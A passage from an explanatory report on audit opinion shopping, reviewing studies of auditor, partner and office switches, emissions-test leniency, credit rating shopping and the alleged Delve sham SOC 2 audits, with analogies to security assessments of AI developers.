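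A company may change auditors because it honestly disagrees with a strict one, as in Dye's theory, or because it wants one who gives in more easily. To distinguish these motives, Choi and colleagues looked at the rest of the accounts, reasoning that a compliant auditor should also allow other doubtful accounting.

The accounts did get worse. Choi and colleagues estimated that unexplained accruals averaged 8.9 percent of assets at companies classed as shoppers, compared with 4.0 percent at other companies with new auditors. The shoppers were also more likely to restate their accounts later, including restatements that lowered reported profits. These results support the less innocent explanation, but the accruals were unusually large both when they raised profits and when they lowered them. If the auditors were simply approving flattering accounts, most of the accruals should have raised profits.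 Companies in trouble may write off a lot at once to make later years look better, or their accounts may just be more volatile than the model allows for.

Companies classed as shoppers paid their new auditors about 6 percent more than other companies paid theirs. Choi and colleagues read this as payment for a favorable opinion. They considered whether the extra money paid for extra work but rejected this because the quality of the accounts fell. The auditors may instead have charged more because the clients were risky and they might have to defend their opinions in court. The fees alone are not enough to rule this out.

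False passes are a more direct test, since they show whether the opinion was wrong. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, published in *Auditing: A Journal of Practice and Theory*, examined financially distressed companies in the United States. Clean opinions were false passes more often at companies classed as shoppers than at the rest, and the shoppers that had switched auditors accounted for the difference. Companies that had apparently kept an auditor because it was lenient showed little sign of worse audits. Restatements followed the same pattern.

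This is some of the better evidence that companies can get an undeserved opinion by switching auditors. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping study says* describes the data as covering more than 11,000 distressed companies. The data come from the same country and years as Choi and colleagues' data, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The result also depends on how well the model measures distress. If the companies that switched were closer to bankruptcy than they looked, auditors no more lenient than others would still have given them more false passes.

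The contrast between switching and staying may also reflect how much an auditor knows about its client. An auditor who has served a company for years can judge a recovery plan by how the company's earlier plans turned out. A new auditor may honestly believe a plan that the old one had good reason to doubt.

The American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal, reported that most companies in the sample had shopped. However, the method counts a company as a shopper whenever it makes the choice that the model predicts will get it the better opinion, even if that choice is to stay. Suppose a new auditor would be stricter for 70 percent of companies, and that 90 percent of companies stay and 10 percent switch, all for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Then 63 percent will stay where staying helps (0.7 × 0.9) and 3 percent will switch where switching helps (0.3 × 0.1), so the method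 would call 66 percent of companies shoppers even though none had shopped.

Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Choi and colleagues from 3,795 annual observations of distressed American companies between 2004 and 2015. However, their main test adds less than it seems to, because it uses the gap between two scores before Φ turns them into probabilities, whereas Lennox used the gap between the probabilities. The gap between the scores is a fixed combination of last year's opinion and company features, all of which the second equation already includes, so it cannot contain new information.

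The paper's results confirm this. When last year's opinion replaced the gap in the second equation, the equation fitted exactly as well, and the new variable was just as statistically significant. The main test therefore shows only that distressed companies with a going-concern opinion were more likely to change auditors. A version using probabilities gave similar results and has this flaw to a lesser degree.

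Desai and colleagues also found that the link between predicted opinions and switching was stronger for clients of firms outside the Big 4, today's four largest audit firms. This fits DeAngelo's expectation that small firms would give in more easily. Lennox had found no sign that an audit firm's size affected the scope for shopping, but warned that the companies most likely to deserve a modified opinion may also tend to choose small firms. In that case, small firms could be more lenient than large ones and still give modified opinions at a similar rate.

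There is evidence of successful shopping in Spain as well as in Britain and the United States. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to an unusually long run of Spanish data and found that companies obtained better opinions by changing audit firms. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were a fluke, but the problem of private information remains because the study used the same method.

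### More generous accounting after a switch

Most of these studies would miss a company that was going to get a clean opinion anyway and only wanted to report higher profits. In their working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao looked for companies like this in the footnotes to financial statements. When a company changes an important estimate, such as how long its machines will last, it has to disclose the effect on profit. Researchers can read that figure in the footnote instead of inferring it from a model.

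The study examined 1,809 auditor switches between 2004 and 2015, comparing up to three years before each switch with up to three years after. It separated accounting changes that managers made at their own discretion from those that involved an outsider, such as a court, a tax authority or an independent appraiser. If managers were shopping for generous accounting, only discretionary changes that raised profit should become more common after a switch.

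The number of such changes rose from 82 before the switches to 180 after them, or from 2.0 to 4.1 percent of company-years. All other changes in estimates barely increased, from 157 to 167. In 25 of the 82 earlier changes and 50 of the 180 later ones, companies assumed that buildings, machines and other long-term assets would last longer or be worth more at the end of their lives. Changes in when companies recognized revenue rose from one to 25. The average change that raised profit also doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent of the company's assets.

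Later events suggest that many of these changes were unjustified, rather than legitimate corrections that the old auditors had been too stubborn to accept. Companies that made them after a switch became about 6 percentage points more likely to have to restate their profits downward, when the average likelihood for the whole sample was under 5 percent. Their stock returns were 26 percentage points worse than those of companies that made similar changes before a switch.

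Among distressed companies, those that made such changes after switching audit firms became about 15 percentage points less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. Higher reported profits probably helped them avoid the warning. The companies could instead have recovered, but the restatements and poor returns make that less likely.

One of the companies, Swisher Hygiene, extended the assumed lives of its assets in 2011, which cut that year's depreciation expense by $1.6 million. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas in 2011. DeFond and colleagues suspected that a company making a generous estimate is often also trying to inflate its profits in less visible ways.

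The circumstances of the switches also suggest shopping. Changes that raised profit were more common when the company had switched in the last quarter of its financial year or had disclosed an accounting disagreement with the old auditor. DeFond and colleagues found that other clients of the new auditor's office made such changes slightly more often than their circumstances predicted, while other clients of the old auditor's office made them slightly less often. This comparison leaves out the company that switched, so that company's accounts cannot explain the difference.

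Still, about 96 percent of company-years after a switch contained no discretionary change that raised profit. Changing estimates is only one way to make accounts look better, so this figure is weak evidence of how common shopping is overall, but it gives no reason to suspect most companies that change auditors. DeFond and colleagues also could not tell whether a new auditor had knowingly accepted a doubtful estimate or had been too unfamiliar with the client to challenge it. Investors are misled either way, but a rule against deliberate leniency would not help an honest auditor who knows too little about the client.

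### Choosing a particular auditor

Lennox's test compares the old auditor with a generic new one, but a company shopping for an opinion can pick a particular firm. Suppose three rival firms would give a company a modified opinion with probabilities of 90, 80 and 30 percent. Their average is 67 percent, so if the present auditor has a 60 percent chance of giving one, the company seems to have no reason to leave. But if it knows which rival is most lenient, it can halve its risk of a modified opinion by switching to that firm.

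*Opinion Shopping and Auditor Demand* (Zhu, 2025) revised the test to deal with this. It dropped the assumption that all audit firms work in the same way and modeled how companies choose among them, allowing for more variation in what clients want. This is closer to how a shopper would behave, but the test still has to infer from public data what each firm would have written.

In *Using machine learning to identify audit opinion shopping*, Wang and Yan (2025) compared six models, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method similar to probit) and random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees). They also analyzed which factors influenced the predictions of the model they selected. Machine learning models can detect combinations of warning signs that Lennox's equations would miss, such as a late switch by a company whose debts are rising.

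A more flexible model still needs examples of companies known to have shopped for opinions before it can learn to recognize others. Managers rarely admit to opinion shopping, and the cases that regulators pursue may be unusually blatant. If researchers instead label the examples with the counterfactual test, the model will learn to reproduce the test's results, including its mistakes.

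## Can a company shop without changing audit firm, and does it shop for opinions on its controls?

The studies so far mostly looked for companies that changed audit firms. They would have missed companies that kept their firm but switched to another of its offices, or pressed it to replace the partner, the senior auditor who runs the audit.

### Replacing the partner

Carl Bass was a technical expert at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. When he questioned some of Enron's accounting, Enron's managers pressed Andersen to take him off the account, and it did. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) cites his removal as a prominent example of such pressure and asks whether it commonly works. The paper studies China because partners there must sign the audit report, which lets researchers see when a partner leaves a client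 before the legal limit on their term.

Their sample contains 11,919 annual observations from 1998 to 2012. They applied Lennox's counterfactual opinion test to changes of partner instead of changes of firm, and found that companies did get better opinions by changing partner. Success was more likely when the client was economically important to the audit firm, as DeAngelo's theory predicts. It was less likely when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, probably because partners in a partnership risk more of their own money on a bad audit.

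The new partners do not seem to have corrected their predecessors' mistakes. Companies that shopped successfully had significantly lower earnings quality, so their reported profits were a poorer guide to how the business was doing. When an opinion improved after a switch, the new partner had also given clean opinions more readily in the past than the old one. An earlier draft, *Stealth Opinion Shopping?* (2014), adds that the partner who left was more often the junior one who ran the audit than the senior one who reviewed it.

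Chen, Peng and colleagues expected to find shopping in China, where lawsuits against auditors were rare, competition for clients was fierce and audit firms had weak control over their partners' work. Their result may not hold elsewhere, and it is uncertain even for China. Xiao (2017), in *The Preference of Partner- or Firm-level Opinion-Shopping*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, applied the same test to 12,765 observations of Chinese companies from nearly the same years. Xiao found companies widely succeeded in shopping by changing firms, but not by changing partners.

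Garcia Osma and colleagues found the same split in Spain. In their working paper, voluntary changes of partner had a "fresh eyes" effect instead, which suggests that the new partners examined the accounts more critically. An audit firm can refuse to replace a partner, or can send someone just as strict, so asking for a new partner may often fail.

Studies by Xiao and by Garcia Osma and colleagues suggest that companies would rather change partners than firms. In Xiao's data, companies whose opinion did not improve after a change of partner tended to change firms next rather than try a third partner. A study that counts only changes of firm would therefore miss shoppers who got a better opinion by changing partners, and would count some of the others only at their second attempt. If Larkspur had asked its assessor for a different team instead of dismissing the assessor, its customer would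 have seen one assessor and one clean letter.

### Moving to another office

American companies must disclose a change of audit firm, and their share price may fall when they do. They can shop for an opinion "under the radar" by moving to another office of the same firm, according to Yu Hou, an accounting researcher quoted in Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* Chen, Francis and Hou studied these office changes in the United States from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies successfully used them to avoid going-concern opinions.

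They then asked which companies had succeeded. Companies with a low risk of bankruptcy succeeded more often. Successful companies tended to choose offices that rarely gave going-concern warnings to companies that then survived. They also had higher earnings quality afterward than unsuccessful ones. Chen, Francis and Hou concluded that most of the successful companies were escaping an auditor who had misjudged them, as in Dye's theory.

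The three findings differ in how strongly they support this. In a hypothetical example, three offices of one audit firm each examine 100 troubled companies, 10 of which will fail within a year.

| Office | Warnings to the 10 companies that fail | Warnings to the 90 that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 30 |
| Expert | 9 | 10 |
| Lenient | 3 | 10 |

Expert and lenient offices give equally few needless warnings, and an office that never warned anyone would give none. If companies prefer offices that give few needless warnings, they could therefore want either expertise or leniency.

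Which companies benefit is more informative. A company that is going to fail cuts its risk of a warning from 90 percent to 30 percent by moving from the strict office to the lenient one, while a company that is going to survive cuts its risk only from 33 percent to 11 percent. If companies were mainly seeking leniency, the weakest should gain most. Only the survivors gain at the expert office, which is closer to what the study found.

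The finding on later earnings is in between. It comes from comparing companies that got a better opinion with companies that did not, and the second group may already have been in worse condition.

An earlier draft, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for moves involving larger offices and offices that specialized in the client's industry. Hou gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that appointed an auditor in Toronto because its financial manager thought an office in Canada's financial center would understand the business better.

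Changing audit firms looks worse than changing offices within one firm. The American Accounting Association reports that among 142 distressed American companies that went bankrupt, 45 percent of those classed as shoppers had clean opinions, compared with 19 percent of the others. When a client only changes offices, the audit firm keeps its fees, so no rival is offering a favorable opinion to win them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinese companies that changed partners also stayed with one firm. American audit firms may have more to fear from lawsuits than Chinese firms do, which would give them more reason to restrain a lenient office.

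A customer who treated every switch of auditor as misconduct would be unfair to many companies, and banning switches would leave some of them with auditors who do not understand their business.

### Shopping for a clean opinion on controls

The opinion on internal controls is the audit opinion most like a security assessment. Auditors call a flaw a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it will let a material error into the accounts, so they have to estimate how likely an error is and how large it could be. An assessor who learns that eleven engineers can copy a developer's model weights without approval has to make a similar judgment.

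Newton and colleagues thought companies would have more reason to shop for opinions on their controls than for going-concern opinions. Investors can often predict a going-concern opinion, because losses and missed debt payments usually precede it. They have few ways to learn about a weakness in a company's controls except from the auditor's opinion, so a company that avoids an adverse opinion can keep the weakness hidden.

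There were already signs that auditors were missing weaknesses or letting them pass. The number of reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 141 in 2011. Controls had no doubt improved, but PCAOB inspectors found that in 15 percent of the audits they examined over three years, the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Between 2005 and 2012, only 22 percent of annual restatements followed a report of a material weakness, and for the rest investors had no such warning that the accounts might be wrong.

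Newton and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to 11,361 annual observations of American companies from 2005 to 2011. In every observation the company had a Big 4 auditor the year before, and in 322 it dismissed that auditor. About 4 percent of the opinions were adverse.

For the average company, a new auditor was 2.5 percentage points more likely to give an adverse opinion, so most had reason to keep the auditor they had. But companies dismissed their auditors more often when a new one was likely to be more favorable. The effect was modest. For a company with the sample's average 2.8 percent chance of dismissing its auditor, the estimates imply that the chance would rise to 4.3 percent if a new auditor were 20 percentage points less likely to give an adverse opinion.

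The effect was much stronger late in the year, which fits what Lennox found about timing. Auditors usually test controls in the second half of the financial year and settle on their opinion near the end. The same 20-point advantage would raise the chance of a dismissal from 0.8 to 2.5 percent in the second half of the year, but only from 2.1 to 2.6 percent in the first half, and the first-half increase was not statistically significant. Of the companies that dismissed their auditors late, 54 percent went to a firm outside the Big 4, compared with 33 percent of those that did so early.

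The test's second equation leaves out last year's control opinion, even though companies change auditors more often after an adverse one. The first equation predicts that new auditors will be relatively favorable to these same companies, so the test may count them as shoppers whatever their reason for leaving. Some may be trying to improve. Ettredge and colleagues found in 2011 that companies with adverse control opinions tended to choose higher-quality auditors when they switched. The timing helps to address this weakness, because a company that wanted a better auditor after last year's opinion could leave as soon as it received the opinion and would have no reason to wait until the second half of the year.

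The evidence is also weaker for the 197 switches from one Big 4 firm to another, where the gap between the predicted probabilities had no clear link to dismissal. Most of the shopping that Newton and colleagues detected therefore seems to involve moves to smaller firms.

They found no shopping for going-concern opinions in the same data, which seems to contradict the studies by Choi and colleagues and Desai and colleagues. They probably found none because few companies in their sample were in serious trouble. Only 91 observations followed a going-concern opinion, so they had few cases to test.

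Some of the clean control opinions were probably wrong. In 1,124 of the sample's annual observations, the auditor reported no material weakness, but the company's accounts contained errors that it later corrected. The link between predicted opinions and dismissals held among these companies too.

*Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* (2023) examined what happened after companies in China shopped for internal control opinions by changing audit partners. Those that succeeded were slow to fix their control weaknesses, and regulators were more likely to punish them. They also had lower earnings quality and more "tunneling", in which controlling shareholders move a company's money or assets to themselves. Investors apparently did not notice, since share prices reacted to these companies' earnings announcements as they did to other companies'.

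The slow repairs are what matter most to anyone who relies on the safeguards. An adverse opinion pushes a company to fix the problem, and a company that has obtained a clean opinion by shopping for it doesn't face that pressure. Similarly, the developers most likely to shop for a security attestation may be those with the most to fix.

### What an adverse opinion costs the auditor

An auditor may go easy on a client that has never threatened to leave, because an adverse opinion on that client's controls could put off other clients. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied 4,996 annual observations of American audit offices from 2004 to 2016. To isolate the effect on an office's reputation, they excluded clients that had received an adverse control opinion and then changed auditor. Each adverse opinion still lowered an office's client growth over the following year by 2.2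 percentage points and its fee growth by 6.1 points.

The loss was greater when the client was large or the weakness severe, and it lasted about two years. When clients with clean opinions left these offices, they tended to choose ones that gave fewer adverse opinions. The clients that remained were on average less likely to have misstated their accounts, which suggests that the riskier clients stayed away. In the version published in 2022, Cowle and Rowe add that offices recovered some of the lost growth when they gave fewer adverse opinions.

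Mauro Botta, a former senior manager at the Big 4 firm PwC, alleged such pressure in a 2018 lawsuit. He said that PwC removed him from an audit at the request of the client's chief financial officer, and that a partner told him the firm could not report a material weakness because it "would not have been market competitive".

Individual partners also face consequences for adverse control opinions. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that audit firms were more likely to reassign a partner who had issued an adverse opinion on any client's controls the year before. These partners then had lower fees and less prestigious clients for at least three years. The effects were stronger outside the Big 4 and when the client was important to the local office.

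Soyoung Ho's *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners* (2023) reports figures from a draft of the research, which used audit opinions filed from 2017 to 2020. After a partner issued an adverse opinion, total fees from that partner's public clients grew 14.7 percent less than other partners' fees did, a difference of about $480,000 for a partner with an average portfolio.

A firm might have good reasons to replace a partner after a difficult audit, such as a client that now needs different expertise. But Bakke and colleagues found no penalty for partners who took over a client and repeated their predecessor's adverse opinion. The firms seem to have penalized the partner who first gave the client an adverse opinion, even though finding a weakness may be a sign of good work. Partners who see this happen to a colleague can feel pressure to avoid adverse opinions even if no client threatens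 them.

### Does competition among auditors encourage shopping?

A company is more likely to find a lenient auditor when it has more auditors to choose from. If each rival firm has a one in five chance of being lenient, a company with two rivals to choose from has a 36 percent chance of finding at least one lenient firm, and a company with six has a 74 percent chance. Competition may also make the incumbent more willing to give in, because the client can leave more easily.

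Newton and colleagues measured competition in each metropolitan area in three ways. Two compared the incumbent's share of local audit fees with that of its closest rival, one across the whole area and the other within the client's industry. The third was the Herfindahl index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares, which is lower when more firms divide the market more evenly.

On all three measures, the link between predicted control opinions and dismissals was clear in the more competitive half of markets and absent in the other half. Suppose again that a company has a 2.8 percent chance of dismissing its auditor, and that a new auditor is 20 percentage points less likely to give an adverse opinion. On the first measure, that chance of dismissal would rise to 5.8 percent in a more competitive market and barely change in a less competitive one.

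The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. When Newton and colleagues used the gap between the scores instead of between the probabilities, they found signs of shopping in both halves. The difference also weakened in some tests that left out moves to smaller firms. Competitive markets may also differ from others in ways the equations do not capture.

Other American evidence points the same way. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that companies were more likely to restate their accounts in metropolitan areas with more competition among auditors. *Audit market concentration and audit quality* supports the GAO's conclusion that greater concentration had not harmed audits. Ciconte and Kitto, whose work appears in Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, treated persistently and unusually high profits as a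 sign of weak competition. They concluded that auditors with such profits were "just providing better audits".

There is also a case for competition between auditors. It lowers prices. Numan and Willekens found in 2012 that auditors charge more when their closest rival is further behind. Competition also lets a company whose auditor is mistaken switch to another. The thesis *Competition, Auditor Independence and Audit Quality* found that competition improves audits by making auditors more independent, perhaps because an auditor with many potential clients depends less on any one of them. *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services* (Ho, 2019) found that audits were best at an intermediate level of competition. Bleibtreu and Stefani's review, *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, describes the evidence on market concentration and audit quality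 as mixed.

These results are easier to reconcile if competition gives buyers more of whatever they want. A company that needs to convince skeptical lenders may look for a strict auditor, and more competition would help it find one at a reasonable price. Where companies mainly want to avoid bad news, as Cowle and Rowe found for control opinions, competition rewards auditors who rarely give it. More security assessors would probably make assessments cheaper and quicker to arrange, but would make them stricter only if developers benefited from choosing a strict assessor.

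## Does shopping for lenient examiners happen in security certification and other inspections?

Motorists gain almost nothing from choosing a strict emissions tester. If a car fails, its owner has to pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes mostly harms other people. In many American states, private garages do the testing, and motorists choose and pay them much as companies choose and pay their auditors. These tests are easier to study than audits because states record failures as well as passes.

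### Emissions tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations earned far more from repairs than from tests. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of which was gross margin for the garage.

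A station risked losing this income when it failed a car. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more competitors nearby were more likely to lose these customers.

Bennett and colleagues counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighborhood and year. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with one more competitor, roughly one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor raised the pass rate about three times as much as the average one, and the rate kept rising until about the sixth.

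A high pass rate doesn't prove leniency, since cars in busy districts may be in better repair. But 442 of the stations tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had no measurable effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch stations.

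The way the test works provides more direct evidence of cheating. The inspector reads fault codes stored in the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after substantial driving. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes was more likely to help an older car pass. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer cars. Part of this difference may be because older cars fail more often, which gives a lenient station more chances to help.

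Stations in their first year responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby competitor raised their pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established stations. Two in five new stations closed within a year, so new stations needed customers quickly. However, new stations with no competitors nearby had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established ones. The estimates imply that new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors nearby, which was unusual.

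These effects are small compared with other researchers' estimates of total cheating. Studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of failing cars. A station with no competitor within two blocks may still have one a mile away, so the New York comparison probably misses some of the competitive pressure. Licensing did not eliminate cheating. In 2010 New York inspected every station at least once, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

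The fixed price limits how far the result applies to security assessments. Security assessors can compete on price as well as leniency, though one way to lower the price is to do less testing.

### Withheld credit ratings

If bond issuers often withhold poor ratings, bonds with only one published rating should perform worse than bonds with several, because some of the withheld ratings were poor.

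*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found this pattern in mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of home loans. Banks divide each pool into tranches, which absorb losses in a set order. Among tranches rated below AAA, the top grade, those with a single rating lost more than those with multiple ratings. Investors seem to have been partly aware of the risk, since the initial yields they demanded helped predict losses on single-rated tranches but not on the others.

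*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) similarly found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with a single rating. But more than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings, so withheld ratings could explain only part of the ratings failure in the financial crisis.

Shopping also occurs with ordinary corporate bonds. Kronlund (2010), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generously each agency tended to rate each company. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from the agencies that favored the issuer, and issuers often delayed less favorable ratings until after the sale. Both patterns were strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. Investors were not entirely fooled, since they demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings.

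### What happened when Europe required two ratings

From 2013, the European Union required issuers to obtain and disclose at least two ratings for securities backed by pools of loans. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) examined 12,469 tranches issued between 1998 and 2018 from seven European countries. They could not see withheld ratings, so they looked for signs that investors suspected ratings had been withheld.

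An investor who fears that a bad rating is missing should demand a larger spread, the extra interest a security pays above a benchmark. Slightly simplified, the equation is:

> ln(spread) = a + b × more than one rating + controls

"More than one rating" is 1 if the issuer published at least two ratings and 0 otherwise. The controls include the published grade, the size and maturity of the tranche, the issuer and the year. For 1998 to 2007, b was −0.206. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the spread, the spread on a tranche with more than one rating was e^−0.206, or 0.81, times the spread on a comparable tranche with one. If the tranche with one rating paid 1 percentage point above the benchmark, the other paid about 0.81 percentage points above it.

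Karimov and colleagues ran similar comparisons for tranches with two and three ratings, and for tranches on which the agencies agreed. Agreement can be a bad sign if every agency gave the grade the issuer wanted, a practice researchers call rating catering.

| Comparison | Spread in 1998–2007 | Spread in 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one rating, compared with one | 19% lower | No clear difference |
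| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Identical ratings, compared with differing ones | 19% higher | No clear difference |

Investors apparently stopped worrying about catering after the reforms, but they still preferred three ratings to two. One explanation is that an issuer could still obtain three ratings and publish only the best two without breaking the rule. But a third rating may reassure investors because it adds information, or issuers may buy one mainly for securities that are safer in ways the controls miss.

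The rule may not have caused the changes, because the financial crisis came between the two periods and probably made investors more careful. Karimov and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effects of the crisis from those of the reforms. Compliance was also uneven, and some tranches still had only one rating after 2013.

Even with full compliance, a second rating would be of little use if both agencies wanted to please the issuer. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If withheld ratings were the only problem, the tranches with two ratings should have defaulted less often. Agencies also raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor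 used more lenient assumptions.

He and colleagues saw signs of catering among AAA mortgage securities too. Of these, 93 percent had two or three AAA ratings, and the ratings agreed 97 percent of the time. Some investors could not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings, so He and colleagues suspect that the agencies supplied them. A developer's customer who asks for a second assessor's opinion could have the same problem if the developer chooses both assessors.

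### Ratings that only the payer sees

Private letter ratings resemble confidential security audits more closely, because the agency gives each rating only to the investor who pays for it. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that American life insurers increased their holdings of privately rated bonds tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025. The insurers say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information.

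Insurers also have a financial reason to want high ratings, because regulators require them to hold more capital against a bond with a lower rating. In 2017 the regulators' national association proposed new capital charges that would raise requirements much more for some insurers than for others. The insurers facing the larger increases took up private ratings faster. If confidentiality were the only motive, the two groups should have taken them up at a similar rate.

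Drexler and Polacek then found that, among bonds insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, those with private ratings defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds of the same grade. The difference was equivalent to about one notch overall, such as the step from A to A−, and about three notches among investment-grade bonds, the safer end of the scale. The private ratings therefore seem to have understated the risk of default.

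Bonds with private ratings paid a spread 1.26 percentage points higher than comparable bonds with public ratings, but much of that difference compensated investors for holding bonds that were hard to sell. A researcher without the default records could easily have attributed the whole difference to inflated ratings.

Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia University also concluded that private ratings were more inflated and less accurate than public ones, according to Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Institutional Investor reports that they found privately rated bonds twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated bonds of the same grade, although agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. In a reply titled *Private Credit*, the rating agency KBRA, which has a commercial interest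 in the matter, disputes the team's methods and its reading of the evidence.

Small, specialized agencies have gained most of this business. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that they rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 four years earlier. The three big agencies rated about 1,000 in both years. This growth is consistent with insurers looking for lenient agencies, but the small agencies may also be cheaper or know the market better.

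In this market the investor pays instead of the issuer, but this doesn't seem to have encouraged accuracy as it should, because the insurer that pays also benefits from a high rating. Similarly, a developer's customer that needs a clean letter only to satisfy its own compliance department may not care much whether the assessor was strict.

### Who chooses the author of a security report

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on a service company's security controls. The service company chooses and pays the firm.

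Large customers often insist on a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, so a software company may want one as quickly and cheaply as possible. Similarly, large merchants and payment processors must show each year that they meet the card industry's security standard. Those that use an outside assessor generally choose it from a list of approved firms and pay it themselves. The list keeps out unqualified assessors, but it may not keep out lenient ones, since New York's lenient emissions stations were also licensed.

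Merchants have more reason than motorists to want a strict examiner, because a data breach would hurt their business. That incentive is weaker if managers think a breach is unlikely, or if they already know about a weakness and do not want to pay to fix it.

### The Delve affair

Delve is an American startup that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In 2026 an anonymous group who said they worked for its customers accused it of arranging sham audits. Their account, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), draws on their own use of the software and on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

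The group alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed the reports without properly checking them. It says more than 99 percent of Delve's customers had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months, and that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical.

Delve denies the allegations and says that independent auditors issued the opinions. According to deepdelver, the company has also blamed jealous competitors.

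Reports can share wording even when auditors tested the controls, because audit firms use templates, and small software companies that rent the same cloud services may have many of the same controls. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or recorded tests of controls that a company did not have, would be stronger evidence that auditors skipped the testing. Readers can check the leaked reports for such signs, but they cannot easily check what the anonymous group says about sales calls and private conversations.

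Some of the allegations concern fabricated evidence. The group says Delve's software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and records of invented security incidents. It also says customers could publish a web page listing impressive security measures before they had done any work. If these allegations are true, this was deception that could mislead even a strict auditor the company had not chosen.

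The auditors' alleged failure to test the evidence is a separate problem. An accountant who signs someone else's conclusions without checking them violates professional standards, no matter how the client chose the firm. The customer may also be a victim, since it paid for an examination it did not get. The group makes several complaints of this kind, saying Delve assured them that the audits were genuine.

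Only the way customers chose Delve comes close to opinion shopping. According to the group, Delve's salespeople promised that a company could become compliant in about ten hours of work instead of hundreds. They quoted one customer $15,000, then $13,000, and then $6,000 when the customer said it was considering a competitor. The $6,000 price included a second certification and a test in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. The customer had 24 hours to decide and signed because it "just wanted to get the job done quickly and move on".

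Delve also allegedly told customers that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. That record would appeal to a buyer who wants a clean report, but it should worry anyone who relies on the report. The writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. People rarely invent admissions that make them look bad, so this part of the account is more credible than most.

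A customer who doesn't want a false report may still end up with a lenient examiner by comparing only price and speed. Suppose an hour of work costs a firm $100, and an honest assessment takes 150 hours while a superficial one takes 30. The honest firm must charge at least $15,000 to cover its costs, while the superficial firm can charge $5,000 and still make a $2,000 profit. If customers cannot tell the two reports apart, the superficial firm will win most of the business.

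An intermediary that steers customers to auditors can make this worse. DeAngelo expected auditors with many other clients to resist pressure from any one of them. But an auditor that gets most of its clients from one software company risks losing them all if it fails too many. Even with 300 small clients, it may look independent of each one and still depend heavily on the company that referred them.

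The Delve allegations cannot show how often companies choose security assessors for their leniency. Finding out would require records of which companies hired which assessors, what the assessors concluded and how secure the companies later proved to be. The records would also need to cover engagements that ended before anyone signed a report, which companies have little reason to reveal. Security failures are also harder to observe than the bond defaults researchers use to check credit ratings, because a company may never discover that it was breached.

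## Does having to disclose a change of auditor deter shopping?

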